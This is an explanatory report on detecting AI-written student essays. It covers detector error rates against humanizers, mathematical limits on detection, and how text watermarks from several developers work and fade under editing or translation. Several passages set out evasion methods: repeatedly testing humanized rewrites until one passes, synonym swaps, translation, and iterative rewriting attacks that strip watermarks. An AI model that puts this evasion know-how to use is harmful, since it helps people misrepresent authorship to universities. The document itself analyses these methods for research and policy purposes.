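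They tested the result on student essays, many by people learning English, and on AI essays on the same topics.

| Detector | AI essays flagged | Humanized AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 95.6% | 34.5% | 1.5% |
| Binoculars | 94.4% | 29.7% | 5.4% |
| Pangram's model, not retrained | 100% | 73.1% | 0.3% |
| Pangram's model, retrained | 100% | 97.5% | 3.4% |

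Retraining seems to close most of the gap, but the retrained model also flagged more than ten times as many human essays (last column). When each model's threshold was set to flag 5% of human essays, the original model caught 95.7% of the humanized essays and the retrained one caught 98.3%. Most of the improvement in the table therefore came from the retrained model flagging more text of every kind, and lowering the original model's threshold would have had much the same effect.

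They also trained their own humanizer on examples that had slipped past the retrained detector. The detector still caught 93.2% of the humanizer's output at the normal threshold, and the humanizer's prose was only as good as the middle tier's.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Karr and colleagues' finding that Pangram 3.2, a later commercial version, caught under 4% of Undetectable AI's rewrites. One possible reason is that Masrour and colleagues trained only on top-tier humanizers. Adding the others raised the false positive rate to 6%. If the commercial product was trained the same way, its training data included no text from Undetectable AI. Excluding the worst writing to protect honest students may also make it easier for tools that write badly to evade detection.

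Bao and colleagues looked for signals that survive rewriting, reasoning that a humanizer changes a text's wording but mostly keeps the ideas the AI chose. Their method has a language model write two more versions of the text, one that is simplified but keeps the ideas and one that keeps the style but changes the subject. Fast-DetectGPT scores all three texts, and a statistical model combines the scores. On humanized text, this raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.85. At a 1% false positive rate, though, it caught only 44% of these texts, compared with 31% for Fast-DetectGPT alone.

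Wang and colleagues asked Jev, a general-purpose model that gives a probability for each possible answer, only whether a person or an AI had written the text. On humanized government texts, Jev's AUROC was 0.86, while four dedicated detectors scored between 0.65 and 0.69. Jev caught 57% of the humanized texts at a 5% false positive rate. At the obvious threshold of 0.5, it labelled 24% of the human originals as AI.

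On 27 August 2025, Turnitin (2025) announced "AI bypasser detection", a feature meant to find text that a humanizer has altered. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) lists it after the original detector of February 2023, a feature aimed at AI paraphrasing in July 2024, and Clarity, a controlled writing environment, in May 2025. The University of Bristol told staff in *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) that the new feature works inside the existing AI report, with no change to the layout or highlighting. Instructors don't get a separate flag, so they can't tell from a high percentage whether Turnitin detected signs of a humanizer.

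Neither the DAMAGE nor the Notre Dame tests included Turnitin, so they don't show how well its new feature works. Bristol's notice points to a risk that buyers may overlook. Staff could resubmit earlier work to check it with the new feature, so a humanized essay that passed in May might not pass in September.

### Four right flags and nine wrong ones

In the previous section's example, a detector with a 1% false positive rate checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a chatbot. It correctly flagged 90 and wrongly flagged 9. If some of the 100 cheats used a humanizer as effective as Undetectable AI was at Notre Dame, the detector would catch only 4% of the humanized essays.

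| Cheats who use a humanizer | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| Half | 47 | 9 | 16% |
| Nine in ten | about 13 | 9 | 42% |
| All | 4 | 9 | 69% |

The detector flags honest students no more often than before, but each flag becomes weaker evidence of cheating as more cheats buy the tool. Universities see only that the number of flags falls from 99 to 13, which could look like a fall in cheating.

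At a much lower false positive rate of 0.1%, the university would have about 1 wrong flag and 4 right ones. Its accusations would usually be correct, but it would miss 96 of the 100 cheats.

Retraining the detector would catch more cheats but wrongly flag more honest students. If all 100 cheats used humanizers like those in Masrour and colleagues' test, Pangram's original model would catch 73 of them and wrongly flag about 2 honest students, while the retrained model would catch 97 and wrongly flag about 31. The university could reduce the false flags by raising the threshold, but it would then catch fewer cheats.

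### Honest editors and evaders

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing is now riskier than evasion, since the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the light edits and at most 4% of the humanized rewrites. They warn that these two rates do not belong in one accuracy table, because a lightly edited abstract counts as a person's work wrongly flagged under the first rate and as AI text that a detector should catch under the second. The right description depends on a university's rules, and at a university that bans all AI help, the flags on light edits would be correct.

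Pangram labelled just 3% of Saha and colleagues' polished reviews "AI", so a student who asks only for a grammar check is much less likely to be flagged than the Notre Dame figures suggest.

Humanizers also make honest editors less likely to be flagged. In the table of results, the detectors flagged 3% to 4% of the light edits after humanizing, about the same as for full AI rewrites. The largest difference in flag rates is therefore between students who pay for a humanizer and students who don't. If students realized this, many honest ones would pay, and a university that found a humanizer on a student's computer would learn little about who wrote the essay.

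Undetectable AI seems to be a waste of money or worse for students who use no AI. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 306 abstracts from before chatbots, but after Undetectable AI rewrote them, Pangram flagged one and GPTZero flagged four.

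## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Detector companies can keep retraining and humanizer companies can keep responding, so the contest has no obvious end unless one side faces a limit. In March 2023, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved such a limit for detectors in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* Even the best possible detector must perform worse as machine writing gets closer to human writing. This does not prove that AI detection is impossible, a much stronger claim, though people often cite it as if it did.

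### How far apart two sources are

Suppose a group of students and a chatbot answer the same essay question. If 20% of the students' essays and 90% of the chatbot's have no spelling mistakes, the gap between the two sources is 0.7 for that set of essays. Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap for any set of possible essays. It is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce any given essay, and 1 if neither could produce an essay that the other might write.

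The essays that a detector flags are also a set. For that set, the gap between the two sources is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which therefore cannot be larger than TV:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

The invented detector in the first section flagged 85% of AI essays and 13% of human ones at its lowest threshold, so the TV between those two groups is at least 0.72. It could be larger, because a better detector might have a wider gap between the two rates.

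The limit on AUROC follows from a drawing. Plot the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, inside a square with sides of 1. AUROC is the area under the curve. The inequality keeps the curve below a line that starts at height TV on the left-hand side and climbs at 45 degrees to the top. The line cuts a triangle off the top left corner, and the triangle's two equal sides are each 1 − TV long. Subtracting its area from the square gives

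AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |

A university could catch 90% of AI essays at a 1% false positive rate only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text were at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues also showed that no tighter formula holds in general, because for any human source they could construct a machine source and a detector that reach the limit exactly.

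One objection is that chatbots choose words with a pseudorandom number generator, so anyone who knew its starting number could predict the text, and the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that without the starting number, no detector could exploit this in a feasible amount of computing time. Developers can keep such a secret for themselves, roughly as they do with a text watermark.

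### Evidence from more text

A month later, another University of Maryland paper, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023), pointed out that the limit applies to a single sample. If a detector can examine several independent samples from the same source, the TV between collections of human and machine samples approaches 1 as the collections grow, even if the TV for a single sample is only slightly above 0. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the single-sample TV quadruples the amount of text required.

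Suppose a detector judges one sentence at a time and marks 55% of a chatbot's sentences as AI, but also 45% of a student's. It is barely better than a coin toss on one sentence. The table shows what happens if it counts its marks over a longer text and flags the text when the count is so high that only 1% of students' texts would reach it.

| Text | Sentences | Marks expected for a student | Marks expected for a chatbot | Typical random variation | Detection rate |
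|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word answer | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.5 | about 9% |
| 2,000-word essay | 100 | 45 | 55 | 5 | about 37% |
| A term's work, 8,000 words | 400 | 180 | 220 | 10 | about 95% |

Between the last two rows the gap in marks quadruples, from 10 to 40, while the random variation only doubles.

These figures assume that each sentence is independent evidence. But sentences in one essay share a subject and a tone, and Chakraborty and colleagues' second formula requires more text when sentences depend on each other. If a detector's scores for any two sentences in an essay had a correlation of just 0.1, 100 sentences would be worth about 9 independent ones, and an essay of any length would be worth at most 10. Several essays on different subjects would then give a detector more evidence than one very long essay.

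In their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when they gave it two texts from the same source instead of one. That gain is larger than expected, since two independent and equally strong readings would usually raise 0.73 to only about 0.81. They built the pairs from a small pool of passages, which may have made the test easier. Their results on length are more convincing. Ready-made detectors improved from roughly 50% to 90% as texts got longer, and longer texts still helped after paraphrasing cut performance by about 15%.

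Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a lecturer cannot ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. But students write several over a term. Pooling these works well for catching a student who has a chatbot write them all. If she used it for only one essay out of eight, the expected count from the detector in the table would rise from 180 marks to 185, an increase well within the random variation. Pooling also endangers an honest student whose own style earns 55 marks per 100 sentences, because the evidence against her grows as fast as the evidence against a cheat. To tell the two apart, a university would have to compare the term's work with something the student wrote under supervision.

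### Thousands of human sources

Both Maryland papers treat human writing as a single source, but a university has thousands of students with different styles and usually judges one document from each. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows that if the university caps every student's false positive rate at 1%, its detection rate cannot exceed 1% plus the TV between the chatbot and the student who writes most like it. If that TV were 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI essays, even if chatbots never improved.

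Garland's 0.05 is an illustration, and the important question is how many students write that much like a chatbot. Garland suggests 5% to 20% at a diverse university, partly because detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays in Liang and colleagues' 2023 test. But a good detector might not make the same mistakes, and Garland accepts that a classifier's failure does not prove that two sources are close.

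Later results suggest a much smaller number. By another of Garland's formulas, the average false positive rate must be at least

share of students close to the chatbot × (detection rate − their TV)

In Masrour and colleagues' tests, Pangram's original model caught all the unaltered AI essays and flagged 0.3% of the human ones, many of them by people learning English. So at most about 0.3% of the human essays can have come from writers whose text is within 0.05 of the AI text. Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram, but the true share would have to be more than ten times higher to reach Garland's range.

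The assignment matters too. Garland expects students and chatbots to write more alike when summarizing a set article in 500 words, because the task leaves both with few choices. Garland expects most students to write less like a chatbot when reflecting on personal experience.

### Do newer models write more like people?

Sadasivan and colleagues predict that detection will keep getting harder, assuming that more advanced models produce text closer to human writing. Nobody can calculate the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text for real prose, because there are far too many possible texts. So they tested the assumption on an artificial language with three-token texts, and on four sizes of GPT-2 after merging its vocabulary into five groups. Larger models came closer in both cases.

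GPT-2 was a base model, which has only learned to continue text. To make a chatbot, developers train a base model further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers, which gives its writing a recognisable style. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave the base and assistant versions of the same models identical openings from human texts and compared continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistants' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

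In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026), Xu, Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. On average, Pangram gave the base version's continuations a 98.8% probability of being human and the assistant version's 17.1%. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), instruction training also widened the difference in predictability between models and professional writers in 18 to 20 of the 22 comparisons.

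Pangram and GPTZero may classify base models' text as human mainly because the vendors train their detectors on text from chatbots, which is what students hand in. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from eight versions of a model, including the base version. The base version was the hardest to detect, but the detector still classified it with 97.3% accuracy. Garland notes that when a detector is tested on equal numbers of human and AI texts, TV is at least twice the accuracy minus 1. Here that means TV is at least about 0.95, although the dataset had only 600 texts.

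*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on model generations. In the study, 15 general-purpose models released between 2023 and 2026 each wrote 1,000 short texts. Each model then judged all of these texts, along with 1,000 written by people.

| Models used as detectors | Missed, text by 2023–24 models | Missed, text by 2024–25 models | Missed, text by 2026 models | Human texts flagged |
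|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 84.1% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024–25 | 39.9% | 39.6% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| 2026 | 7.2% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |

Text from 2026 models is harder to detect, and the newest detectors missed about twice as large a share of it as of text from older models. But new detectors did far better on new text than old detectors did on old text. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99.2% accuracy, which implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.98. The human texts may have been easier to recognise than a new student essay, because they came from a public dataset that the 2026 models may have seen in training, and nobody had tried to disguise the AI texts.

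*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) presents detection as possible only until models imitate human writing well enough, and it assumes that such imitation is the goal of their training. That assumption fits base models better than chatbots, whose developers reward answers that people rate highly. But the assistant style results from that training, which developers could change.

### Impossible, avoidable or too risky

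The evidence does not support the claim that detection is impossible in principle. For essays in a chatbot's ordinary style, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing seems to be well above 0.9, where the maximum is 1. However, *Who Wrote This? Turing, Total Variation, and the Mathematics of AI-Text Detection* (Schnell, 2026) shows that a text is proof of AI authorship only if no person could have written it, and hardly any ordinary prose meets that condition.

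Nobody knows the TV for humanized essays, but good detection results give a lower bound. In Wang and colleagues' test on government texts, Jev caught 57% of the humanized versions at a 5% false positive rate, so the TV for those texts was at least about 0.5. If the true value is close to that, even the best possible detector would miss nearly half of them at a 1% false positive rate. If it is much higher, detectors still have room to improve.

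A separate, well-supported claim is that detection fails against a buyer who can test her text before submitting it. This does not depend on TV being small. Suppose a detector flags 97.5% of humanized essays, as Pangram's retrained model did in Masrour and colleagues' test. If each rewrite were an independent attempt, a student who made 28 versions would have an even chance that at least one would pass. At the 65 cents a text that Bao and colleagues paid, the 28 versions would cost her about $18. She would then submit a version that the detector had already cleared, so its published detection rate would not show the university how likely it was to catch her. In practice, rewrites of one essay tend to share the features that set off the detector, so she might need many more. Sadasivan and colleagues found that five tries were enough to fool most of the detectors they tested, all from 2023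 or earlier.

The student's advantage depends on access to the detector her university uses, since two detectors can score the same humanized text very differently. A university is in a stronger position if students cannot use its detector.

Whether a detector can meet the error rate a disciplinary panel needs depends on the kind of text. Pangram meets a strict error limit on unaltered chatbot essays, but no detector has met one across polished, humanized and very short work. Published error rates are averages, and a panel usually cannot tell whether a particular student is one of the few whose natural style sets off the detector. But the panel can ask the student about the essay. Schnell compares this with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator chooses each question in light of the previous answer. The limit on detectors applies only to the finished text, and the student's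 answers are new evidence.

A university that only wants to know how common AI use is can use a much weaker detector. Suppose a detector has Jev's rates, flagging 57% of AI-written essays and 5% of the others, and it flags 1,800 of 10,000 essays. If AI wrote 2,500 of the essays, the detector would flag 1,425 of those and 375 of the other 7,500, for a total of 1,800. The university could therefore estimate AI use at about 25%, even though about a fifth of the flagged students would be innocent. The estimate would be too low if students used better humanizers than the ones in the test.

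## How does a text watermark work, and what removes it?

The limit in the previous section applies to detectors that see only the finished text. An AI developer can avoid it by using a secret key to control how its model picks words. Anyone with the key can then recognise the text, even if it is just like what the model would have written without a watermark. But the watermark consists of the model's word choices, so it fades as people or other programs change those words.

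### One word, with and without a key

Anthropic uses the example "The weather today was cold and…", which Claude might continue with "overcast" or "grey" but never with "sugary". Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, supposes that the model gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%. Without a watermark, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.8 and "grey" otherwise.

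With a watermark, the number comes from a pseudorandom function, a formula that combines the secret key with the last few words. The results look random to anyone without the key, but the same key and the same words always give the same number. The model still writes "grey" in about 20% of such places. Someone with the key can recompute the number at every position and check whether the words agree with them.

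A single match means little because it often happens by chance. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 post from the French AI company Mistral, compares a watermark to a series of coin tosses produced from a secret number. An ordinary coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 of those tosses in a row. The evidence grows with each further match, and likewise with the length of a text.

### Counting green words

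Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a mathematically simple method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model writes each token, the method uses a key and the preceding token to randomly split the vocabulary into a green list and the rest, then raises the probability of the green tokens. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens without running the model. If half the vocabulary is green, someone who doesn't know the lists will write a green token about half the time.

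For a text of n tokens, of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

In 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, a person would write about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 140 green tokens has a z-score of 5.7, and fewer than one unmarked text in 100 million would score that high. If rewriting leaves only 110 green tokens, the z-score falls to 1.4, and about 9% of unmarked texts would score at least as high. A developer that accepts a 1% false positive rate would need a threshold of about 117 green tokens.

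A strong preference for green tokens makes very short texts detectable, but it also changes what the model writes. The chance of 25 green tokens in a row without a watermark is about 1 in 34 million, so a model that wrote only green tokens could be detected from that few. To see the effect on word choice, suppose a model would normally choose "grey" 20% of the time and "overcast" 80%, and the watermark multiplies the odds of a green word by seven. When only "grey" is green, its chance rises to 64%. When only "overcast" is green, the chance of "grey" falls to 3%, and when both words are on the same list it stays at 20%. These four cases are equally likely, so the model writes "grey" about 27% of the time. Over a whole essay, less likely words would appear more often than they would without the watermark.

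### Changing only the source of randomness

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, proposed a mark that leaves the probabilities alone. The key and the preceding words give every candidate token a number u between 0 and 1, and the model writes the token with the highest value of

u^(1/p)

where p is the probability that the model gave that token. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) describes the rule as choosing a token that is both highly probable and has a high keyed number. If the key gives "overcast" 0.5 and "grey" 0.9, their scores are 0.42 and 0.59, and the model writes "grey".

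Over all possible keyed numbers, "overcast" still wins exactly 80% of the time. Its score is below any value x with probability x^0.8, and the score of "grey" is below x with probability x^0.2. The chance that "overcast" has the higher score is therefore

∫ 0.8x^(−0.2) · x^(0.2) dx = 0.8, for x from 0 to 1

because the two powers of x cancel. The same cancellation works for any number of candidates, since their probabilities add up to 1.

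The detector adds up −log(1 − u) for the tokens in the text. On unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. When a watermarked model chooses between two equally likely words, it picks the one with the larger u, and the term averages 1.5. A total of 300 from 200 such choices would be seven standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. Where only one word is possible, the term averages 1 with or without the watermark.

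Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding words determine the next word, so a user who asks the same question twice may get the same answer. Mistral's method keeps the rule but picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so the detector has to try every set.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by a tournament. In a one-round tournament, the model draws two candidates using its ordinary probabilities, and the key gives each word a score of 0 or 1. The candidate with the higher score wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose the model gives "grey" a 20% chance and "overcast" an 80% chance. If only "grey" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so its chance rises to 36%. If only "overcast" scores 1, the chance of "grey" falls to 4%. If the scores are equal, it stays at 20%. The four possible pairs of scores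 are equally likely, so the average chance of "grey" is still exactly 20%.

The published version runs 30 rounds with new scores in each. Drawing all the candidates for 30 rounds would take about a billion draws per token, so the software calculates the winner's probabilities directly. Google runs the tournament after the model has cut its vocabulary to a shortlist, so the tournament cannot pick a word outside that list, such as Anthropic's example "nubilous". Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, and Anthropic adapted it for Claude.

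OpenAI's textGrain, announced in October 2026, limits how far the key can influence each choice. Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, gives a simplified example in an interview with Fan Xiaoli (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. A model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, each word still has a 50% chance, and under any one key the model can still produce either word.

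Entropy measures that freedom. It is 1 bit for an even choice between two words and 0.88 bits for a 70/30 choice. In Li's example, the key uses about 12% of the entropy, while under Aaronson's rule it uses all of it. A developer using textGrain sets a budget, the largest share of the entropy that the key may use.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes the full method, which works on groups of words. The software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks, give each block a random score in each of several columns, and select one column for the next token. It then solves an optimization problem to shift each block's probability towards the columns where the block scores well, as far as the entropy budget allows, while keeping the block's average probability across the columns equal to the model's original probability. The detector adds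 up the scores of the tokens it finds, much as Aaronson's does.

### Why scattered edits do so much damage

Changing one word also disrupts detection for the words after it, because their keyed numbers were computed from the original word. SynthID-Text normally uses the four preceding tokens, so a token still carries the mark only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance of that is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%.

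The table applies this to the green-list example, in which 140 of 200 tokens are green, using a window of four preceding tokens. Where the mark has been lost, half the tokens are green by chance.

| Tokens changed | Positions still marked | Green tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 140 | 5.7 |
| A quarter, in one block | 73% | 129 | 4.1 |
| A tenth, scattered | 59% | 124 | 3.4 |
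| A quarter, scattered | 24% | 110 | 1.4 |
| Half, scattered | 3% | 101 | 0.1 |

A student who replaces the last paragraph of a chatbot's essay with her own would leave most of the watermark in place. Replacing every fourth word instead would erase nearly all of it from a text of this length, though a reader would still recognise the essay.

Some designs avoid the problem. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* describes one that takes its numbers from a fixed secret sequence instead of the preceding words. A swapped word then damages only its own position, so changing a quarter of the tokens would leave about 130 green tokens. But an inserted or deleted word shifts all the later positions, so the detector has to search for the right alignment.

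A shorter window would also help the watermark survive editing. With only one preceding token, 56% of positions would survive when a quarter of the tokens change. But short windows recur often, so an outsider who collects enough of a model's output could work out which words the key tends to favour after them. Researchers have shown that people who learn a watermark this way can add it to text that a person wrote. Shortening the window may therefore make forgery easier.

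A longer text can make up for some of the watermark signal lost to editing. When 24% of the positions survive, a detector needs about 18 times as much text to reach the same z. In the example, a 2,000-token essay with a quarter of its tokens changed would still have a z of about 4.2. People who paraphrase also tend to keep some phrases whole. When people heavily paraphrased text watermarked with the green-list method, the watermark was still detectable after an average of 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

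### What the developers' tests found

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results for textGrain at a false positive target of 1%. On psychology text, the detector caught roughly four in five 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI said the rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

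The editing test used 400-token texts, about 300 words each. Li's interview gives the figures:

| Words replaced with synonyms | Marks detected |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The watermark survived editing a little better than expected for a four-token window. If the signal shrank as in the earlier table, detection would fall from 92% to roughly 45% and then 8%. A shorter window or edits that fell close together could explain the difference.

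Student essays are usually longer than 400 tokens, and a 1,500-word essay has about 2,000. If OpenAI's signal kept growing as slowly as it did between 200 and 400 tokens, the detector would catch about half of 1,500-word essays after a 25% synonym swap. If the signal grew faster, with the square root of the length, the detector would catch about three-quarters. Both figures are rough extrapolations, and a humanizer changes much more than a quarter of the words.

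According to Rijo, the mark mostly disappears when someone translates or rewords the text. A translation replaces every token, so the detector has nothing left to match. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving words with the same meaning in different languages the same keyed number. Mohamed and Gubri (2025), in *Scaling Robustness to 100+ Languages via Back-Translation*, found that such marks still fail under translation into languages with fewer resources, because the model's vocabulary contains too few whole words in those languages to group by meaning. Their own detector translates the suspicious text back into likely source languages, out of 133 candidates, and looks for the translation with the strongest mark. Each extra language adds another chance of a coincidental match, so this kind of detector needs stronger evidence.

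Translation can also add a mark. Claude chooses every word of a translation it produces, so the English version of a student's own Spanish essay would carry Claude's mark. But when Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the student's, and the few corrections may carry too little of the mark to detect. AI detectors handle this case worse because they sometimes label polished human writing as AI.

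The main published tests of SynthID-Text measure quality. Google served a watermarked model to some Gemini users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. Anthropic reports that the differences were not statistically significant, and that raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. OpenAI's tests on its Astra model found no meaningful loss on standard benchmarks. These results agree with the mathematics, which shows that each word keeps its original probability when averaged over keys.

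SynthID-Text also needs a fair amount of text. Intento's *What AI watermarking means for automatic translation* reports that, at a 1% false positive rate, detection in Google's published tests became reliable only over hundreds of tokens. Intento sells translation services, and the texts it deals with are often much shorter. The original and the glossary also leave the model few choices of wording. Short-answer questions in a university course pose a similar problem.

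*Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) tested SynthID-Text against paraphrasing, synonym swaps, mixing with other text, and translation into another language and back. How much the translation damaged the watermark depended on the quality of the machine translation. The researchers also built a variant that chooses words partly by meaning and survived such changes better. Li sees watermarks based on meaning as one way forward, though a difficult one. For now, he expects textGrain to catch mainly people who paste a chatbot's answer unchanged.

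### How much evidence textGrain gives up

Limiting the key's influence should leave less evidence in the text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out how much less for texts that are more heavily edited as they get longer. They assume that in a text of n tokens, a share n^(−p) still carries the mark, and the model's most likely next token has a probability of about 1 − n^(−q). A larger p means heavier editing, and a larger q means more predictable prose.

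A detector can provably find textGrain's mark in long enough texts if p + q is below 1/2. The limit comes from comparing the total signal, about n × n^(−p) × n^(−q), with the random variation, which grows like √n. Aaronson's mark is detectable if 2p + q is below 1, a weaker condition. His rule picks an unlikely word only if its keyed number is extremely close to 1, so a few surprising words can provide strong evidence on their own.

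For example, if p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, about 16% of positions in a 10,000-token text still carry the mark, and the model's most likely word has a probability of about 97.5%. Aaronson's mark would be detectable in long enough texts of this kind, but textGrain's would not. When many next words are plausible, q is 0 and the two conditions are the same. TextGrain's disadvantage therefore affects predictable text such as formulas and standard definitions, and probably matters little for a reflective essay.

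Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the fixed number of columns in textGrain's construction. They give an example of another mark that uses the same amount of entropy and stays detectable where textGrain's does not. They also propose a new test for textGrain's mark. OpenAI's simple sum can detect the mark wherever any test could if the number of columns is fixed, but the new test's rate of missed marks falls faster as texts get longer.

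Developers disagree about whose watermark is strongest. OpenAI said textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for the comparison. Mistral reports that its own method caught 91% to 95% of 256-token texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than SynthID-Text or textGrain when each mark reduced the variety of the model's answers by the same amount. Each company was comparing its own method with competitors' methods, and neither result is much evidence of how well the marks work on edited text.

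### False alarms with a fixed key

The main advantage of a watermark for a misconduct panel is that its false positive rate can be calculated. A student who writes her own essay cannot know the key, so her words should match its pattern only by chance. AI detectors' error rates are measured on test essays, so they may not apply to a student whose writing differs from those essays.

*Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the false positive rate is usually calculated as an average over all possible keys, whereas a developer uses one key for everything. In their example, 90% of keys never flag human text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a developer that drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of human texts until it changed the key.

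The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several marks. OpenAI's detector is not public, so they rebuilt textGrain from its technical report. TextGrain's average false positive rate stayed near the advertised 1%, but some keys had much higher rates. One likely reason is that people reuse phrases. If a key happens to favour the words in a common phrase, every text containing it gets a higher score. Writing in subjects full of stock phrases would be affected most.

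The more accurate of SynthID-Text's two published detectors, which Google and Anthropic probably use, has no formula for its false positive rate. The developer has to set the threshold on a sample of unmarked text, so it holds only for similar text. On Python code, the false positive rate exceeded the advertised rate for every key that Dao and colleagues tried. Across the text and image watermarks they tested, the worst false positive rates were above 40%. Neither company has published its exact settings, so Dao and colleagues tried to reproduce the detector in use, and their figures may not carry over to Gemini or Claude. But a detector calibrated on web pages may well have a different error rate on lab reports.

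Their remedy for marks with a formula is a stricter threshold. Suppose a developer wants an overall false positive rate of at most 1%. It can allow a 0.5% chance of choosing a bad key and a 0.5% false positive rate if the key is good. To guarantee both, it should set the threshold so that the false positive rate averaged over all keys is at most 0.5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000. With an average that low, no more than 1 key in 200 can have a false positive rate above 0.5%.

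In the green-list example, the stricter rule would raise the requirement from 117 green tokens to 129. The unedited text, with 140, would usually still be detected, but the version with a tenth of its tokens changed, which averages 124, would usually be missed. Dao and colleagues found that the loss of detection was small for most marks, but they tested marked text straight from the model. For edited essays, protecting honest students from a bad key would reduce detection more.

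### Can any mark survive?

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued that a determined attacker can remove any watermark without knowing the key or even how the mark works. They assumed that the attacker can judge whether one answer to a question is as good as another, and can make small random changes to a text that sometimes preserve its quality.

The attacker changes the text, keeps the change if the quality holds, and repeats. After enough changes, the text is practically a random pick from all the good answers to the question, so nothing links it to the watermark's key. A detector that flagged it would also have to flag many good answers that never had a watermark, and its false positive rate would be too high to use. The argument applies to any watermark because it makes no assumption about how the mark works.

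Zhang and colleagues used one language model to change watermarked text and another to judge its quality. They removed three published watermarks, including the green-list mark, with only a minor loss of quality.

The argument assumes that an attacker can reach any good answer by small steps without ever accepting a worse one. This is plausible for an essay with thousands of acceptable versions, but less so for a short proof, where most small changes introduce an error. However, a short proof also has little room for a watermark. *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, by Mazor, Morgan and Pass, studies whether such predictable text can carry a watermark that is invisible without the key and hard to remove.

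Cryptographers have replied that a watermark only has to withstand attackers who cannot write equally good text without the marked model, since those who can have no reason to use it. Under assumptions of this kind, they have proved that removing certain marks must reduce the quality of the text. They also ran experiments on two small models that carried the mark in their parameters. The strongest attack they tried halved the detection rate only when text quality had dropped to 0 out of 100.

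Both results can be true, because they assume attackers with different abilities. The cryptographers assume an attacker who is worse at writing than the marked model. A student with a humanizer is closer to the attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand*, since the humanizer may run on another language model nearly as good as the one that wrote her essay. That model can rewrite the whole text in one pass instead of in hundreds of careful steps. She pays for the subscription, and the rewrite may get some names, numbers or quotations wrong.

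### What humanizer sellers promise

Websites offering to remove "ChatGPT watermarks" appeared in 2025, well before OpenAI announced textGrain. Many of them delete unusual spaces and invisible characters, which some people had noticed in ChatGPT's output and taken for a hidden mark. Deleting these characters would not affect the watermarks described here. Anthropic's and OpenAI's watermarks are patterns in the words themselves and add no characters.

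The calculations above suggest that a humanizer that rewrites sentences would remove most of the mark from a short essay. Whether it removes enough from a long essay to avoid detection depends on how many runs of about five tokens it leaves unchanged. Some humanizers only swap words for synonyms, which is similar to the editing in OpenAI's test, where the mark was still detectable in 17% of short texts after a quarter of the words had changed.

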